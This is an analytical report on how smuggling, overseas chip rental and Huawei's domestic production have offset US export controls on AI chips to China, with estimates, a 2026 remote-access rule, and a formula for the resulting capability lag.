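Chinese developers who cannot replace American chips with domestic ones may still be able to use American chips. Intermediaries can smuggle restricted chips into China, or developers can rent access over the internet to chips in foreign data centres. Smuggling and renting together may provide about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies, though the estimates are rough.

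Smuggling starts with a company outside China that is allowed to buy the chips. It orders them, usually inside complete servers, and passes them on instead of installing them where it said it would. This breaks American export law, but selling the chips within China is legal, so dealers there are fairly easy for journalists to find. Renting computing power abroad was mostly lawful until November 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network.

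### How many chips smugglers have moved

For the first year of the controls, Chinese companies had little need to smuggle chips, because Nvidia sold them versions of its best chips with slower connections but about the same computing speed. The United States restricted those versions too in October 2023, and newspaper investigations found a busy black market in 2024.

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It puts the amount smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time, and about a third of the computing power inside China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's computing power.

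To reach this figure, Epoch AI began with indictments and press reports of chip smuggling, which together allege almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. Its median estimate was 530,000.

The estimate of how many chips were smuggled depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators are assumed to have found. Epoch AI allows for detection rates from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. If 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged total really reached China, the true amount is 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and less than 190,000 at 80%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so the median draws partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects the rate to be higher than for many other kinds of smuggling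 because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

The other calculation starts from the number of dealers in China. Reporters had counted 70 to 100 in 2024, and Epoch AI multiplied a range of 38 to 150 dealers by about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each. For 2025, it used a wider range for the number of dealers. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that the final users arrange the rest themselves. The median estimate was 700,000, and the range of estimates was even wider. Epoch AI then combined the two results, giving more weight to the one based on documented cases.

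Two earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, used their figure for 2024 and added an estimate for 2025. The table gives the results in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's conversion of Grunewald and Fist's estimate. Medians for single years need not add up to the median for the whole period.

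| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from Grunewald and Fist) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips the smugglers chose. Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed a smaller share. The estimates are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk built on Grunewald and Fist's work and Epoch AI borrowed their model of the dealers, so their agreement only modestly supports the totals.

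### What the prosecutions add

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the documented total, and neither has been proved in court. In the larger one, the US Justice Department indicted several employees of the American server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, in April and May 2025. They also allege that the buyer had nowhere to put most of the servers it ordered, so Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion reached China. This case alone led ChinaTalk to raise its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

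The other large case is Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Most of the remaining cases on Epoch AI's list are far smaller. In one, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100 chips believed to have reached China. Some restricted buyers have also obtained Nvidia chips. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes records of purchases by blacklisted universities.

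If a few companies really handle most of the trade, closing them might cause a shortage, as closing two chemical suppliers did in 1995. But big schemes are easier to detect, so their share of the trade may be smaller than the known cases suggest. The newspaper investigations found many dealers who sold a few dozen chips a month, and shutting them down one by one would be as hard as shutting down pharmacies.

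### Rented chips and China's total

Smuggled chips are only part of the computing power available to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's total.

| Source of computing power | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
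| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made in China, mostly by Huawei | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents make up a third of the chips inside China. If the total also includes ChinaTalk's estimate of computing power rented abroad, the smuggled share falls to a little under a quarter.

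A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, independently estimated the total from how much computing China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

Renting is the largest source in the table and the least well understood. Nvidia and AMD report their sales, Chinese chipmakers publish accounts, and smuggling cases at least reach the courts. A rental leaves no shipment for customs officers to record, and until November 2026 no US export rule made cloud companies report their Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud providers how much of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would say, so it added up the known projects and multiplied the total by a guess to account for the rest. The biggest unknown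 among the projects is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Even less is known about "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

It is also unclear how useful rented chips are. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that distance should not matter much for training and that Chinese limits on exporting data were a more likely obstacle. The reader is probably right about distance, because during training most data moves between chips in the same building. Nvidia will not repair smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk could not establish how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

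### How much of the lost supply came back

Calculating a displacement share requires knowing how many foreign chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Subtracting the 460,000 H100-equivalents they bought legally from that number gives the amount the controls removed.

China's present total gives a rough idea of how many chips Chinese companies might have bought without the controls. The controls are unlikely to have increased that total, so suppose the companies would have bought at least 3 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than they now have from all sources. A more ambitious build-up might have taken 6 million, or 30% of the world's stock. The controls would have removed about 2.5 million in the first case and 5.5 million in the second.

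Rented chips count as displacement only if the controls caused the renting. ByteDance and other Chinese companies with foreign customers would have used some data centres abroad anyway. The table combines Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling with ChinaTalk's median estimate of renting and shows the displacement share under different assumptions.

| Share of renting caused by the controls | If China would have bought 3 million | If China would have bought 6 million |
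|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 12% |
| Half | 46% | 21% |
| All | 66% | 30% |

If the median estimates are right, smuggling and renting abroad have therefore replaced between an eighth and two-thirds of the lost supply. The share could be as low as 5% if the lowest estimate of smuggling is right and the controls caused none of the renting. With the highest estimates of both, the two routes would have replaced all of the lost supply. Counting domestically made chips would raise all of these figures.

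The calculation also attributes some effects of China's decisions to US policy. After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume in July 2025, China restricted imports of it, so part of the later shortfall was China's choice.

The earlier halt in H20 sales, from April to July 2025, is a simpler test because the lost supply is easier to estimate. Chinese buyers had bought H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s in a little over a year, so a three-month halt removed perhaps 50,000 H100-equivalents. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of banned chips during those months, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. That is close to the estimated loss, but only the increase in smuggling counts as replacement, and smugglers were already active before April. The H20 is also better at running models than its H100-equivalent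 rating suggests, so the two amounts are not quite comparable.

### Do these figures mean the controls failed?

The figures could mean that the controls have failed. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, smuggling and renting supply 52% of China's computing power, more than legal imports and Chinese factories combined. Chinese companies also got some of the newest American chips this way, while the chips they could legally buy were weaker. ChinaTalk considers the controls on the newest chips "impotent" where Chinese developers can use those chips remotely.

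On the opposite reading, China still has much less computing power than it would have without the controls. Even if smuggling and renting replaced 66% of a loss of 2.5 million H100-equivalents, China would still be short by about 850,000. If they replaced 30% of a loss of 5.5 million, it would be short by almost 3.9 million.

Both can be true, and the disagreement is mostly about how many chips China would have bought without the controls. If it would have bought only about 3 million H100-equivalents, its own chips could have filled the remaining gap, and the controls would have changed where its computing power comes from more than how much it has. If it would have bought 6 million, the controls have left it with much less computing power than it would have had.

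Prices provide some evidence that does not depend on this guess. In two cases on Epoch AI's list, dealers sold servers worth $180 million for about $230 million (28% extra) and servers worth $50 million for about $103 million (106% extra). Buyers would not pay that much extra if they could easily get the same chips elsewhere. These cases are too few to show how large the shortage was, but they make it hard to argue that the controls had no effect.

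### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed rents computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and US officials suspect it of also sending chips to China. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since its founding in 2023, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Most of the 50,000 missing processors seem to be Blackwells, so Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, or 39% of the total on its list. The missing chips did not necessarily go to China, and Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none did.

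The US Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Public Trust Tracker had found no charges or court filings by 1 December 2026 and lists the investigation as unconfirmed by the Justice Department.

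Megaspeed denies the reports. It says they are "not supported by verifiable evidence" and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe*, 2026).

The affair became a political crisis in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid damaging relations with China. If so, diplomatic concerns may have limited enforcement as much as a lack of evidence did.

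Singapore confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that were sent to Malaysia and may have gone on to another country. Malaysia opened its own inquiry. It later advised data centres not to serve seven companies on US blacklists, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

### The US rule on remote access

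On 16 November, the week after Huang resigned, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on renting computing power. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and it took effect on 19 November.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company based elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. The Bureau will decide each application individually.

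"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Garcia Herrero (2026) notes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that almost any AI data centre would exceed it. Morrison Foerster adds that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, and that the owner of chips already abroad needs a licence before starting to use them for such customers.

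Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. US-based companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files regular reports, but the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to their data centres. The Bureau threatens penalties, such as import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

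Several kinds of access remain outside the rule. Chinese companies can still rent less than the limit, and they can use any amount for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a customer sees. This exemption may matter for companies like ByteDance, because the same chips can often train other models and an outsider may struggle to tell how the chips are being used. The Bureau describes the rule as covering overseas data centres, which seems to leave out chips that Chinese customers rent inside the United States. The stated penalty for existing data centres is losing future chips, which is a weaker threat to an operator with no plans to expand.

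Enforcement also depends on what suppliers know about their customers. The rule requires them to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but the Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to learn what happens to chips after delivery. Bills in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track the chips.

### What has happened since the rule

Chinese developers appear to rely heavily on computing power rented abroad. Moonshot AI normally releases a major model about every six months, but it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The delay began before the rule, partly because American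 companies had made distillation harder, but one source thought the rule could push the release into 2027.

Moonshot's forecast supports part of each reading. If losing rented chips would double the time between models, renting must have replaced much of what the earlier controls took away, and Moonshot must have no easy substitute ready. But the forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access, while the rule allows exemptions and licences. Moonshot may also find other suppliers before its next release.

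The rental market has moved as it would if Chinese demand were falling. The hourly price of a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 to $7.19. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian data centres have been looking for American customers for their capacity. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, but projects there that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026).

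If American companies take over the rented chips, the world will have as much computing power as before, but less of it will serve Chinese developers. This would still meet the Bureau's aim, but it would not limit dangerous uses of AI by the new customers.

A 7% fall over less than four weeks is small, and rental prices can change for many other reasons. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that Chinese companies had been rushing to rent chips abroad before the rule. That rush may have pushed up the October price and given some companies enough capacity to delay a shortage. Czech methamphetamine producers similarly increased output before new limits on medicines. Existing data centres have until February to get a licence, so most of the rule's effect could not have appeared by early December.

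## Chips made at home in response to export controls

A Chinese developer that can neither smuggle nor rent American chips can buy Chinese ones, most of which come from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together, those chips would have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes in the same year. Huawei's main obstacle is getting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States has restricted since December 2024.

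### What a country has to replace

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. A country that wants to make its own AI chips has to replace foreign suppliers at five stages.

- Design. Huawei has designed AI chips since at least 2019. Its newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.
- Fabrication. A factory prints circuits on the logic die, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the machines that print the finest patterns, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. It also wastes more. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's.
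- High-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers stack memory dies on top of one another and place them beside the logic die, so that data arrives fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron supply Nvidia. China's best hope is CXMT, which already makes ordinary memory in large quantities.
- Packaging. Another factory joins the logic and memory with thousands of tiny wires. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, and it is one of the country's stronger stages.
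- Software. Programs have to divide the work among thousands of chips. Developers find Huawei's software harder to use than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

A chip needs all five stages, so the weakest one limits the output.

### Why memory limits Huawei

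*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in 2026 Huawei would have enough logic dies for about 5 million chips but enough memory for only about 300,000. Each chip needs both, so on that estimate the lack of foreign memory would cut Huawei's potential output by about 94%.

The shortage took more than a year to arrive because China had built up a stockpile. The United States announced its memory controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of memory to China. China had collected about 13 million stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's best chips at the time. Huawei had also obtained 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of US rules. Many of the "Chinese" chips of 2024 and 2025 therefore consisted largely of foreign parts, and counting them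 as domestic production overstates what Chinese factories could replace.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026. Epoch AI's higher estimate depends on where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
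| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. The largest group of chips avoids high-bandwidth memory (HBM), much as methamphetamine producers changed their recipe when they ran short of pseudoephedrine. The 950PR processes a user's request well, because that step mostly takes arithmetic. It is less suited to generating the answer, which requires fetching the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Large Chinese companies have ordered the 950PR, although Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models.

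Prices suggest that HBM is still scarce. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a report that Huawei was telling some customers to find their own memory. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei sells chips with own-brand HBM but has not named who makes the memory. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high.

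Controls on memory act earlier in the supply chain than controls on finished chips, and controls on chipmaking equipment act earlier still. A ban on Nvidia's chips limits what China can buy this year, while a ban on equipment limits how many chips and how much memory it can make in later years. Equipment controls have worked best where there is only one seller, as with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Controls on other equipment have gaps. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American rules six months late or never, which gave Chinese companies time to order years' worth of machines. Older ASML machines that can make chips like Huawei's also remained legal. In June, Feith (2026) told the US Senate in *AI and the American Dream* that Japanese and Dutch suppliers were still undercutting the controls.

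### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, its share would be only 6%. Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM account for about 120,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

If Huawei had no other memory, it could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, but Nvidia would by then be making almost 100 million. Huawei's share would be about 1%. Epoch AI separates Nvidia's advantage into two factors, which multiply to give the total:

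| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | Almost 200 times | About 100 times |

In 2026, memory is a far bigger problem for Huawei than its weaker logic dies. By 2028 the dies matter almost as much, so extra memory alone would not let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese factories in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

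These figures compare theoretical speed. Huawei's share in 2028 is higher, at 3.2%, when measured by how fast the chips can move data to and from memory, which often matters more when running a model. But Huawei's software is poorer, so customers probably get less out of each chip than the specifications suggest.

### More optimistic forecasts

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind in HBM. Futurum expects China to have a chance to catch up in 2028, when the industry moves to a newer kind of memory. Its forecast that CXMT will ship HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, in 2026 already looks too early. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes only trial production, with mass production possible in 2027.

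Most of the disagreement is about what to measure. A generation gap compares the best chips each side can make, while Epoch AI estimates the total computing power of the chips produced. China could be one generation behind and produce only 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Forecasts also differ on the speed of individual chips. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about three times as fast as the best Chinese one, down from roughly ten times in 2018. Epoch AI now puts Nvidia's lead at about seven times and expects it to reach 17.5 times in 2027. The two comparisons use different kinds of arithmetic, so the gap may not have more than doubled in a year. But it may have widened somewhat, because Huawei shrank the logic dies in its latest chip, probably so that SMIC could make more working ones, and Nvidia is selling a new generation.

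In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China increases its HBM capacity 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but four to six times the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use today from all sources. If a dangerous use of AI takes a fixed amount of computing power, a country can reach that amount even if its share of the world total stays small.

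### Half the market but little computing power

The research firm TrendForce projected in December 2025 that Chinese suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei is on track for the largest share of any company. It can lead that market despite its tiny share of world output because market share doesn't measure how many chips buyers get in total.

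Suppose Nvidia sells 100 chips in a country and a local company sells 50, a third of the market. If export controls then shut out Nvidia and the local company increases its sales to 75, it has the whole market, but buyers get half as many chips as before.

Huawei expects to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to late October, or about $12 billion every ten days.

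The Chinese suppliers' share of legal sales may also be well above half now. TrendForce projected that foreign companies would hold the rest of the market, but Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in the spring that the company's share in China had fallen to zero. Figures for legal sales exclude smuggled and rented chips.

### The stalled H200 sales

The United States made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, but hardly any arrived. The chip has over six times the processing power of the H20 and is much better for training than anything else legally available in China, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Chinese companies placed orders, but US rules required buyers to use the chips inside China, while the Chinese government told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware mostly for their operations abroad.

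In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had been pressing staff to approve sales faster, so American licensing was probably not the main obstacle. Beijing then let in a limited number of H200s to ease a shortage of training chips (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia was still assuming no revenue from data centre chips in China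 for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote one of the earlier smuggling estimates, had expected China to acquire computing power equivalent to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000. He had expected H200s to provide about 60% of it and Huawei about 25%. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per B300, the total is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, including 480,000 from H200s and 200,000 from Huawei.

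The 20,000 H200s known to have arrived by August are about 4% of the number he expected. But if Epoch AI's estimate is right, Huawei will produce more than four times as much computing power as he expected, and more than his median forecast for all sources combined. He may have been badly wrong about where the computing power would come from but fairly close on the total. One reason he may have underestimated Huawei is that he expected the HBM shortage to hold it back, but half of its chips now use other memory.

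### Did the controls create the competitor?

Huang argues that US export policy has "already largely backfired". Nvidia has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the case for it is good.

The controls brought customers to Huawei. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, and developers trained more than 90% of the 130 notable Chinese language models of 2017–2024 on Western hardware. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent now order from Huawei. Guaranteed sales make investment safer, and Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

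Customers also help Huawei improve its chips and software by finding faults that it can then fix. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend chips before releasing it in April 2026, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* notes that it is unclear how much of the training used them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production, though only as a correlation.

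The main reply is that China was going to build this industry anyway. A 2017 government plan already named hardware as a weakness in Chinese AI. Feith, who wants tighter controls, points out that China came to dominate batteries, solar power and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions. When Washington offered H200s in 2026, Beijing itself limited the purchases, which protected Huawei's sales.

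Beijing's limits were partly a response to American policy, however. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, describes a fear that imports would make China's AI dependent on a foreign supply that Washington could restrict at any time. Years of changing US rules must have strengthened that fear. The 2017 plan is also weaker evidence than it looks. It predates the controls, but Chinese developers kept buying Nvidia chips for years after it, and most of the customers for domestic chips came only after the controls began.

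The controls probably gave Huawei customers and experience sooner than it would otherwise have had them, although it was already making AI chips. Keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei orders, but restricting memory and chipmaking equipment stops it from filling them. A memory ban can in turn help CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, by guaranteeing it Huawei as a customer. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* reports that both companies will present research on advanced memory at a leading chip conference in February 2027.

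### Scarcity now and capacity later

An export control can cause a shortage now and make substitutes cheaper later. Suppose a control deprives a country of a million H100-equivalents a year for four years, and the domestic industry that grows in response then makes half a million more a year than it would have without the control. The country would need another eight years to make up the 4 million it lost. Whether the control was worthwhile depends on how much those first four years mattered.

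Huawei's plans for after 2030 show how a restriction can push a company towards a new method. Because SMIC cannot print finer circuits, Huawei intends to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It says its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into the same area. If the method works for AI chips, it could help Huawei get around the export controls, as the P2P recipe helped Mexican methamphetamine producers get around restrictions on pseudoephedrine.

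AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips, partly because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone-sized dies work, only about 12% of dies the size of those in the biggest AI chips would work at the same defect rate. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1% of the large ones. Huawei does not plan a stacked AI chip until 2030, and Nvidia expects to have one in 2028. Huawei can still import most of the tools for joining two layers, but export controls cover some of the tools it would need to reduce defects or add a third layer.

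## How much capability a compute shortage takes away

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet by most estimates the best Chinese models are less than a year behind the best American ones. The gap is this small because a model's abilities also depend on how efficiently its developer uses the chips. Training methods improve every year, so a developer with few chips can eventually match a model that once took many more to train.

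### From a shortage to a delay

Suppose that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls g-fold a year, and that one developer has k times less computing power than the leader. After one year the developer needs g times less than the leader did, and after two years g × g times less. It reaches the leader's old level when this saving equals k. The wait is the capability lag. In years, it is:

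lag = ln(k) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If k is 8 and g is 3, the requirement falls to a third after one year and a ninth after two, so the lag is a little under two years (2.08 / 1.10 = 1.9). Other values of g change the answer a great deal:

| Yearly fall in computing needed (g) | Lag with 8 times less computing power | Extra lag from each further halving |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.0 years | 12 months |
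| 3-fold | 1.9 years | 8 months |
| 5-fold | 1.3 years | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 0.9 years | 4 months |

Each halving of computing power adds the same delay. By ChinaTalk's estimates, smuggled and rented chips provide about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. If g is 3, losing all of those chips would set the companies back roughly another eight months.

The formula assumes that both developers know the same methods and that the gap stays constant, with neither adding chips. In practice both add chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If both developers' stocks grow c-fold a year, the gap stays eightfold, but the follower's new chips shorten the lag to ln(k) / ln(g × c). With g at 3 and c at 2.6, the lag is about one year instead of 1.9. If the leader's stock grows faster than the follower's, k rises and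 each new model takes longer to match.

It is also unclear which gap to use for k. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The gap between individual companies can be larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, a 14-fold gap. If both stocks grow 2.6-fold a year, though, raising k from 8 to 14 adds only about three months to the lag.

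### Training efficiency and the price of use

The value of 3 for g is close to a published estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a margin of error from five to 14 months. Closing an eightfold gap takes three halvings, so if neither side adds chips, the lag could be from 15 months to three and a half years.

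Later models give a rough check. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score and, for some models, estimates how many operations the training took:

| Model | Date | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 33 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 | 137 |
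| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

The updated DeepSeek-V3 came out two years after GPT-4, used about a sixth as much computing power and scored higher. That implies a g of at least 2.5.

DeepSeek-R1 is harder to explain. Its May 2025 version matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after that model's release, with an eighth of the computing power, and methods don't plausibly improve that fast. DeepSeek may have used its chips unusually well, or it may have learned from the outputs of American models. The comparison may also be inaccurate, because American companies rarely publish how much computing power they use and Epoch AI has to estimate it.

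The price of using a model falls much faster than the cost of training one. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, a figure that reflects cheaper hardware as well as better models. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. These figures don't belong in the lag formula, which needs the rate at which training becomes more efficient. Using 13 would give a lag of ten months, which is close to what evaluators measure, but the match would be a coincidence.

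### Do better methods need large computers?

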